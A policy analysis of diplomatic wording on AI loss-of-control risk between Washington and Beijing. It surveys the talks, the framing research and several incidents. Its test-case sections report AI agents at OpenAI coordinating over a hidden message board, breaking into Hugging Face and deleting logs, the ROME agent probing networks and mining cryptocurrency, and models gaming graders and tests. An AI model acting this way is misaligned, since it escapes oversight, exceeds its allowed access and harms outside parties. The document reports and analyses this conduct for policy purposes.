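# Wordings for AI control risk that Washington and Beijing can both accept

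## Control risk and the US–China talks so far

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system that is doing harm. It became a subject of diplomacy between the United States and China in 2026. US and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, but the meeting went badly. Talks resumed under Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

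Officials on both sides find it fairly easy to talk about criminals who abuse AI, or about the general need for human control. They find it much harder to say that an AI system might escape its developers' control because it pursues aims they never intended. Diplomats and researchers have therefore looked for milder wordings. To judge a wording, readers need to know which risk it has to describe, and news coverage often fails to distinguish between misuse, misalignment and loss of control.

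### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm done by a person or group using an AI system as a tool, for example when a swindler has a chatbot write convincing letters to pensioners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams, fraud and blackmail among the documented cases, and describes growing evidence that criminals and groups associated with states use AI in cyberattacks. In all of these cases the system does roughly what its user wants, and the harm comes from how the user chooses to use it. Governments know this kind of problem well and have police forces, sanctions and export licences to deal with it.

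Misalignment is different because the problem lies in the AI system itself, which pursues aims, or acts on dispositions, that its developers did not intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to repair a program until it passes its tests, and the assistant, without being asked, rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. This can happen because developers train a model largely by rewarding results, rather than writing its behavior line by line. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them whether or not the program works. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use, so that developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

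If a misaligned assistant rewrites a few tests, someone can notice and restore them. Loss of control begins when that kind of correction fails, as an incident in July 2026 shows. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, reported that some 700 AI agents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing a more powerful model. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.) Independent investigators found that the agents had worked out a secret way to communicate, coordinated the break-in, and edited and deleted their activity logs. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out until Hugging Face told it.

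OpenAI could not stop the episode while it was unaware of it, so for that period the episode fits the definition of loss of control, although it was a brief and limited case.

The incident also required no criminal, terrorist or hostile government. According to the newspaper, the agents carried out the hack during an OpenAI test, using a route the company had not approved, and the deleted logs hid that route from the people whose job was to intervene. In this sense, loss of control can follow from misalignment alone. Remedies for misuse do little in such a case because there is no account to suspend or suspect to arrest, and the party that must change its conduct is a well-meaning developer.

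Bengio and colleagues make this distinction in their table of contents, where cyberattacks come under malicious use and loss of control comes under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. Their work has some diplomatic standing because more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to its advisory panel. The list of nominators includes China but not the United States. However, the panel gave only technical feedback, and the text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government, so it should not be taken as a statement of Chinese policy.

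The categories do overlap. A criminal might release an agent that he cannot recall, which would be misuse and loss of control at once. And control can fail where no system has a wrong aim. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writers on the subject never say what control is. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that this takes four things:

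- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- parts whose goals agree well enough with the whole.

Misalignment is a failure of the last item. An operator also loses control when her instruments mislead her or she reacts too late, and an AI system well short of superhuman ability can cause this.

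Chin and colleagues define "loss of control" broadly enough to include a society that can no longer secure its own food supply or other things it cares about. The narrower sense is more useful for diplomacy, because an inspector can find out whether an operator was able to stop a given system but could hardly find out whether humanity still sets its own goals. But their list also shows that a government can promise in a communiqué to prevent loss of control while thinking only of faulty instruments, slow operators or criminals, and leaving out misalignment.

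### What an official admission costs

The idea of an AI race is the main reason Washington expects an official statement on control risk to hurt it at home or against China. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that US policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI, which they see as a winner-takes-all contest. An official who says that frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) could escape human control invites the reply that American companies should slow down, or that Congress should regulate them. Trump has rejected both. In September, the Los Angeles Times reported, he argued that regulation would cede ground to China and called the growing concern about AI dangers a "hoax". In Shenzhen in November he again warned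 that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He has voiced a vaguer caution, saying of the technology that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Admitting the risk would also help China, because its diplomats already argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances, and the companies furthest ahead are American.

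Beijing's reluctance to acknowledge control risk has more to do with being behind in AI. Leaders of China's top AI laboratories say openly that they lack computing power, and the US government restricts sales of advanced chips to them. If Chinese negotiators accept that frontier AI may escape control, the obvious next proposal is a limit on frontier development, which would lock in the American lead if adopted now. In September, after a researcher's warning set off a debate about AI safety in the United States, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the Los Angeles Times reported. Yet the same article describes a text by China's spy chief, published days later, which warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also told the newspaper that Xi had named technological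 loss of control as a risk in a speech in July. Chinese leaders will therefore speak of the danger to a Chinese audience, but they may be less willing to concede it to the Americans. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Joe Biden, thinks it would be a "huge leap" to infer from the Party's fear of uncontrollable AI that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, especially from a weak position.

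### Geneva, May 2024

The first attempt at talks ran into these problems. It grew out of a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two sides authorized a diplomatic effort, and in May 2024 a large American delegation arrived in Geneva with high hopes.

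Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which they regarded as another American effort to hold China back. The Geneva talks did not produce the emergency line, and in May 2026 officials were still exploring how to revive the idea.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor at the time, attributes the failure to Chinese suspicion. He told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American initiative that would restrict a capability as "a trap". If he is right, the quality of the American arguments about runaway AI made little difference. A delegation that expects a trap will treat the danger as a pretext and ask about the restrictions it already faces, which in 2024 were restrictions on chips.

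Sullivan also gives a different explanation. He says Chinese leaders were less gripped than Americans by the prospect of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Their policy was to spread AI through factories, robots and online services, so misalignment and loss of control struck them as abstract and not very relevant to the AI they were deploying.

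Wording can help a good deal if suspicion was the obstacle, because a text that restricts nobody's development gives a suspicious delegation less to fear. It can do little if the obstacle was disbelief, which takes evidence to change, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks, doubts the disbelief explanation. He says that Chinese technologists follow the American field closely and that China's lag is not a strategic choice. That would favor suspicion as the explanation, but Remler and Sullivan both served on the American side, and a Chinese delegate might give a quite different account.

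Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi reached an accord on AI and nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, summarizes it as a shared view that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans. Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal". It was much easier to accept than what the Americans had raised in Geneva because it concerned only one use of AI, did not affect AI development or chips, and did not require either president to say anything about what an AI system might do of its own accord.

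Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. Interest grew in the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic presented Mythos, a model whose ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. The fear that brought the two sides back to talks was largely about AI as a weapon, which is closer to misuse than to misalignment.

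### The meetings since Geneva

- Lima, November 2024: Biden and Xi agree that people will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz recalls.
- Beijing, May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to begin talks on AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times.
- New York, 20 September 2026: trade delegations hold what Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as the first AI dialogue under their consultation mechanism.
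- Washington, 23–25 September 2026: during Xi's state visit the two sides agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, Xinhua reports.
- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet again, and Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, Euronews reports.

In the week before the New York round, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that an AI dialogue ahead of the Washington summit looked entirely unlikely. The dialogue did take place before the summit, as part of a trade negotiation in which Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence, without describing what was discussed.

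The later public accounts are also thin. After Washington, the two governments did not settle on a common name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI, while Xinhua kept using "AI". According to the September announcement, another round of the dialogue was due in November, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of Shenzhen, has one sentence on AI and mentions no separate round. VOA reports that an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent described on television afterwards, appeared in no written statement.

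The next occasion for talks is the summit of the Group of 20 large economies, to be held near Miami on 14–15 December 2026 (Slovak news agency TASR, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi are expected to meet there for the fourth time in the year. As early as July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported from unnamed sources that US officials had removed much of the substance from its agenda and were treating the summit as a setting for the two presidents to meet.

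Disputes over chips may well crowd out AI safety at the Miami summit, as they did in Geneva. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Xi's team now had to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further controls. The US–China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the summit.

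Negotiators under that kind of pressure will prefer wording that requires few concessions. They can refer to criminals and terrorists, human control, or incidents without either president having to concede the race or accept a limit on development. No criminal was behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Would a wording that both governments can accept still cover a system like that, which does harm in pursuit of aims nobody gave it?

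## How a wording lowers political cost, and how to test what it leaves out

Some mild wordings would cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face and others would not, and the difference can come down to a few words. Suppose that an American negotiator starts with a blunt sentence and offers it to her Chinese counterpart:

> A frontier model may pursue aims its developers did not intend, and people may be unable to stop it. Each government will therefore halt work on any frontier model, released or not, as soon as tests show signs of such aims, and will inform the other government.

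Neither capital is likely to sign this. The sentence has five parts, and she can soften each of them separately:

- the cause of the harm (a model's unintended aims);
- the event (people cannot stop the model);
- the scope, meaning which systems the sentence covers (every frontier model, released or not);
- the trigger, meaning the moment at which a duty begins (signs of unintended aims in tests);
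- the duty itself (halt work and tell the other government).

### Softening one sentence

She might begin with the cause and write that "criminals may misuse a frontier model". An American official can say this without suggesting that American companies are building something they cannot control, and a Chinese official can say it without supplying an argument for limits on development. But this wording no longer covers a model that goes wrong with no criminal involved. The trigger has to change too, because tests must now look for abilities that would help a criminal, such as hacking, instead of signs of unintended aims.

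Next she replaces "people may be unable to stop it" with "it may cause serious harm". Every government has agencies that deal with serious harm, but a machine that nobody can stop sounds like science fiction to some officials and like grounds for a moratorium to others. The change in wording can also change how officials judge an incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, so an official who measured the harm might call the July break-in minor. An official who asked whether OpenAI had been able to stop its agents would notice that they were out of its control for more than a week.

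Restricting the scope to "AI products available to the public" means neither government has to look inside company laboratories, where the most valuable secrets are. It also leaves out internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without release. This scope would exclude the model that drove the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never meant to release.

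Drafters can move the trigger for action from a test result to "after serious harm has occurred". Officials who act on a test result must stop a product that has not yet hurt anyone, probably over its maker's objections, and they will look foolish if the test was wrong. After a disaster they will meet much less opposition, but they can no longer prevent it.

The duty to halt work is probably the most expensive part in Washington, where officials would see it as handing ground to China. So she writes that each government "will consider exchanging information". Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown?*, an article on the language of UN climate talks, quotes a description of "consider" as a "slippery word", because governments that agree to consider something have not decided anything. The sentence now reads:

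> Because criminals may misuse AI products available to the public, each government will consider exchanging information with the other after serious harm has occurred.

Almost any government could sign that, and it would have to do almost nothing afterwards.

The two sides find it hardest to agree on the cause of a loss of control, but a text can sometimes leave the cause out. For example, it could say, "If people are unable to stop a frontier model, released or not, the government responsible will inform the other within a day." Without naming a cause, this sentence would cover both the July break-in and a model that a terrorist had set loose. A communiqué could instead name misalignment openly but oblige the governments only to consider it.

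Leaving out the cause does more damage in a text meant to prevent harm than in one meant only to report it. Officials who think criminals are the problem will check customers' identities, while those who think the model itself may be the problem will test it and watch what it does inside the company.

### Four ways to lower the cost

The simplest way to make a wording politically easier to accept is to blame an outsider. Criminals and terrorists are not party to the talks, so nobody there has to defend them. Both governments already police them, so a promise to act against them adds little to what each state does anyway. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the usual response. When hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to attack other organizations, the company banned accounts, notified victims and worked with the authorities.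 A government could easily promise help of that kind.

Officials can also tie the risk to an interest they already hold. China's spy chief, for example, presented runaway AI as a threat to Communist Party control. A Party official can worry about that without having any opinion on artificial general intelligence. An American official might talk about protecting companies from hackers or keeping customers' confidence in AI products. But the interest is likely to shape the duty that results. A ministry that fears for Party control may work hard to stop AI from spreading forbidden ideas and pay little attention to a coding agent that cheats on its tests.

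Appealing to an interest in AI's benefits may even weaken support for rules. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and lowered their support for regulation. The experiment did not concern control risk, so it only hints at what might happen when diplomats present safety as a means to growth.

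A third method is to make the risk sound like ordinary engineering. On 21 July 2026, when it first disclosed its part in the break-in, OpenAI (2026) called it a "security incident during model evaluation", a phrase that could also describe a stolen password. On 26 August the company wrote that its models had taken "misaligned" actions and called the episode a "warning shot" that raised the possibility of loss of control. OpenAI may have used the milder words in July because it had not finished investigating. Still, someone who read only the July headline would not have learned that the company's own agents had done the hacking.

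A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security policy center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions the same break-in and refers to "unexpected AI failures". It also says that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident. Chinese readers can take this as an argument for cooperation that reflects well on China, and the commentary contains no admission that a model pursued its own aims.

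Engineering language can still be specific. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an AI agent called ROME, whose developers are linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The paper classes ROME's misbehaviour during training under "general-security issues", a category that includes drifting away from a goal, concealing side objectives and manipulating logs. An American safety researcher would call most of that misalignment. A Chinese negotiator could borrow the list from a Chinese paper without adopting an American theory about AI.

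### Leaving a term undefined

Negotiators can also make an agreement politically easier to accept by leaving a term undefined, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive ambiguity in Middle East peacemaking* describes it as choosing an expression ambiguous enough that both parties can accept it while keeping their original, contradictory positions. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the example of UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which each side could interpret in its own way. "Loss of control" could serve the same purpose. An American diplomat might take it to mean a model that resists shutdown, while a Chinese diplomat might think of a criminal's runaway program, and both could sign a promise to prevent it.

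Climate negotiators have sometimes agreed on a fairly specific duty while leaving the reason for it vague. Under the UN climate convention, governments agreed that developed countries should take the lead. *Global Climate Change Governance*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, recounts that they disagreed on whether the reason was those countries' historical responsibility or their stronger capabilities. The convention still gave forty industrialized countries and economies in transition a target of bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States and China could similarly agree to report any AI model that its operators cannot stop, while continuing to disagree about why models misbehave.

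*Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz, 2016) collects devices of this kind from Biniaz's own work as an American climate negotiator. One is the passive voice, as Grist notes. For instance, a promise that "systems will be kept under control" commits nobody in particular. Another is "non-prejudice" language, which lets a government accept a text without changing its position on other matters. Such a clause might have helped in Geneva in 2024. If the Americans had offered to state that nothing in the text affected either side's position on chips, the Chinese delegates would have had less reason to suspect a trap, although they might not have believed the assurance.

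Ambiguity can cause trouble once officials have to carry out an agreement. In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, Fischhendler (2008) accepts that ambiguity helps negotiators finish a deal, and uses the Israeli–Jordanian water agreement to study when it starts to harm the management of a shared resource. Water managers usually have some time to argue about a vague clause, but officials responding to an AI system out of control in another country's networks have very little. If the two governments never settled what counts as loss of control, those officials may spend the first hours finding out whether the agreement applies.

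*What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?* draws on the bargaining that followed the Dayton, Good Friday and Oslo accords and argues that an ambiguous text can also invite further dialogue if the parties handle its ambiguities reasonably. Chinese and American AI experts already have meetings where such dialogue could begin. According to Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, their discussions cover the clarification of terms as well as loss-of-control risks. But experts cannot bind their governments, and a definition they work out may expose a disagreement the negotiators preferred to leave alone.

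### What experiments on framing have found

If a wording lowers political cost, officials should be readier to accept it, but researchers have hardly tested this on officials. The closest test is a field experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Working with a think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and the rest only introduced the think tank. Compared with the plain introduction, stories raised engagement, measured as clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, by 34 percent, and expert information by 28 percent. Emails about technological competition and emails about ethics did equally well.

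The stories in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) included one about growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. American politicians, then, do not seem to need talk of a race before they pay attention to AI. But the study measured state legislators' clicks, which do not show support for a policy, and state legislators do not have to negotiate with a Chinese delegation. The researchers sent the emails in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and none of the frames concerned loss of control.

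Other experiments have tested messages on the public, whose opinion affects an official's political standing at home. In tests with 1,063 respondents, *AI risk communication for public mobilization* found that existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children were the strongest themes, which gives politicians some reason to prefer talking about them.

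The Hugging Face break-in may have made control risk easier to talk about. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the opinion-research firm Engagious, reports that catastrophic risks became plausible to focus groups once moderators introduced the break-in as a real example of harm. The example also prompted participants to talk about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the moderators' script had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so the effect still needs to be tested in an experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. This is evidence against critics' concern that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present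 harms.

Only one of the experiments directly tested messages about the US–China race, and it dates from 2019. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published by the research group GovAI, gave Americans one of three short news articles or none. One article urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Another warned, with a quotation from Elon Musk, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. The Hawking article had little effect, so a friendlier tone may not achieve much by itself.

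The same survey asked Americans how likely the United States was to cooperate with China on various AI problems. The average estimate was highest for value alignment (building AI that acts on human values), at 48 percent, and lowest for preventing abusive surveillance, at 40 percent. The gap is small, but these respondents evidently did not think the two countries had to avoid the subject of misalignment.

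Several studies have surveyed Chinese respondents, mostly about what kind of rules they want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Across all countries, a proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation first. In China the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). People in most of the countries preferred international to national regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference.

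The finding about national regulation is more awkward for negotiators. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so neither the Chinese nor the American public seems to object to regulation itself, but they may object, or at least be indifferent, to rules agreed with foreigners. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Officials tend to come from that group, so a wording that appeals to the public might appeal less to them.

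Gallego, Kuo and Raviv's *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* reports a similar experiment, run in 2024 with 45,135 people in six countries, including China and the United States. The experiment varied who had written an international AI agreement, and respondents across the countries preferred leadership by the United Nations. The proposer of a text may therefore matter as well as its content, which fits Jake Sullivan's view that Chinese officials distrust American initiatives because they are American. Zhang's published dataset, *Data for* (2026), comes closer to a test of framing. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read about visible or invisible AI risks from one of six kinds of source, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Its measures cover trust, credibility and fear, but not agreements between states.

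In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of elite Chinese students, misaligned AI ranked lowest among possible causes of human extinction. Yet 60.7 percent of the students thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. At least among these students, one could win support for cooperation without first persuading them about the risk of misalignment.

None of these studies had Chinese respondents choose between wordings for loss of control, and none tested diplomats or national officials in either country. Claims that a phrase carries little political risk in Beijing or Washington therefore rest on what officials have said, signed or refused to sign.

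### The test cases

Four real events offer a more direct way to find out what a wording leaves out.

| Event | Did a person intend the harm? | Had the developer released the model? | Did outsiders suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (July 2026) | No | No, in the case of the main model | Yes |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | No | No | None reported |
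| ROME's behavior in training (reported December 2025) | No | No, it was still in training | None reported |

The espionage campaign is the clearest case of misuse. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity involving Claude Code, its programming agent, and later attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They breached a small number of them and took private data. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Despite this independence, Claude worked toward the attackers' aims throughout, so this was misuse rather than misalignment. Anthropic made the attribution itself and says it can see only how people use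 Claude.

In the Hugging Face case, people had set the agents a task but had not told them to attack anyone. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills under reduced safeguards, using an evaluation of 898 tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of these, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from that group. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on outside services. They entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and then Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers. An internal research model was responsible for most of this, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI writes of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account,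 said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automatic grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. The research organization METR (2026) also concluded, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR found that about 1,200 agents, including the roughly 700 that joined the attack, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

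However, OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier signs, and OpenAI says that one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission as early as late May. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the weeks between then and 7 July.

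That account also differs from the Los Angeles Times' report that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face about the escape. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that its investigators linked the alarm to the intrusion a day later and it then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI did not stop the agents while they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

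CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. Anyone who prefers to describe the break-in in engineering language can cite the evidence about security. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says that its monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI also saw complex cheating become more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model, and training went on to reward it. Better security would have kept the agents in, but the developers would still have had a model that was increasingly disposed to cheat.

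In the third event, a developer acted before any known harm. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the Wall Street Journal). This was OpenAI's own decision, and another company might have read similar results differently, especially as models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

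The fourth comes from China. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers on which developers were training an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* reports that the team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. The violations kept recurring, and when the developers compared the times with their training records, they found that the outbound traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. It had probed the internal network, opened a connection to an outside address, and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The paper describes no victim outside the company. The account is the developers' own, and no independent investigation backs it, but they had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing incident. Their experience makes it harder to dismiss misalignment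 as a theoretical American concern.

The softened sentence about criminals and public AI products covers at most one of these four events, and possibly none. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and no one has reported serious harm from GPT-6.1 Astra or ROME. The sentence might cover the espionage campaign, but if Anthropic's attribution is right, a state backed the hackers, and Beijing would be unlikely to agree to call them criminals.

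The sentence that requires a government to report any frontier model that people cannot stop, whatever the cause, does better because it covers the break-in at Hugging Face, though the one-day reporting deadline would have to start when the company found out. It does not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was able to hold back. It probably does not cover ROME either, because ROME learned partly from the output of stronger models, including Claude, and so was unlikely to count as a frontier model. To cover both, a text would need a duty triggered by what developers see in training and testing, and it would have to apply to less capable systems too.

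## Risk from non-state actors and other third parties

On 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would begin talking about AI and set up a protocol on best practices. Its purpose, he said, was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026). He did not suggest that a model might do harm unless the wrong person was using it.

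The immediate worry was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the model had exposed serious flaws in software, and banks and other companies were hurrying to repair their networks. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks on repairs and planned to help smaller banks next. A finance minister had good reason to think first about who could use the model, because a tool that finds flaws for a bank's engineers will also find them for criminals.

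Bessent's sentence could refer to stealing a model or to misusing it through a paid account. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has the fullest access because he can run it on his own computers with nobody watching. A fraudster with a paid subscription can exploit the same model, but the company can read his requests and close his account. AsiaOne describes the protocol as meant to stop bad actors "exploiting" the most powerful models, which covers more than theft.

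### What Beijing says about terrorists and criminals

Chinese officials used similar language well before Bessent did. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries to fight the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025, is more detailed. China Daily quotes its warning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework's drafters also expect open-source models to make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

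The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer think its drafters wrote mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, which makes it better evidence of what the drafters believe than a speech at the United Nations would be.

An American reader could misunderstand the document's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons of mass destruction. The phrase refers to dangerous knowledge reaching the wrong people, which is a misuse risk. A separate part of the document covers people losing control of AI itself, and suggests circuit breakers and a "one-click control" for extreme situations.

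Unlike Bessent's wording, which is about who possesses AI, the Chinese texts are about what people do with it. The 2023 initiative also gives every country an equal right to develop and use AI, and Chinese officials, who face American chip controls, have an obvious reason not to promise to deny anyone a technology. In September 2026 the Chinese account of the Washington summit, as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, said the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That phrase doesn't specify who is misusing AI, so a Chinese official could apply it to a foreign government as easily as to a gang.

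### Why both capitals can afford it

An American official who blames terrorists for the risk does not accuse any American company or give Congress a new reason to regulate one. Bessent could also present the protocol as a benefit of winning the race. He told CNBC that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". The most obvious American contribution would be to guard the models more closely. Washington would want to do this even without an agreement, because it would also protect the models from Chinese spies.

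The wording is close to Beijing's own. A Chinese official who accepted it could tell colleagues that the Americans had come around to China's 2023 proposal, and the Party has always believed that private groups should not hold dangerous tools.

Some of the details would be harder to agree on. "Extreme forces" resembles the language Beijing uses to justify its policies in Xinjiang, and American officials might refuse to sign it. Bessent said the United States would "put in US best practices, US values" and then take them to the world. A Chinese vice-premier seems very unlikely to sign a text that says this.

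### The measures that follow

If the danger comes from outsiders, the first job is to stop them stealing model weights. The RAND Corporation study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identified 38 ways an attacker could do this and proposed five levels of security. A company at the lowest level can probably stop an amateur. The third level should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and only the fifth should stop the best-equipped states when they make theft a priority. A protocol aimed at non-state actors would therefore justify the third level, but it would give companies no reason to adopt the much stronger security needed to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

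Companies can also screen their users, much as banks check who is opening an account. They might let anyone get help with a spreadsheet but require proof of identity and employment before giving access to advanced hacking skills. Determined attackers will lie, as the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign did when they told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm.

A third approach is to limit what the model can do for any user. Framework 2.0 proposes keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data. This is more promising for weapons than for hacking, because a programmer who repairs security flaws needs much the same knowledge as an attacker who exploits them.

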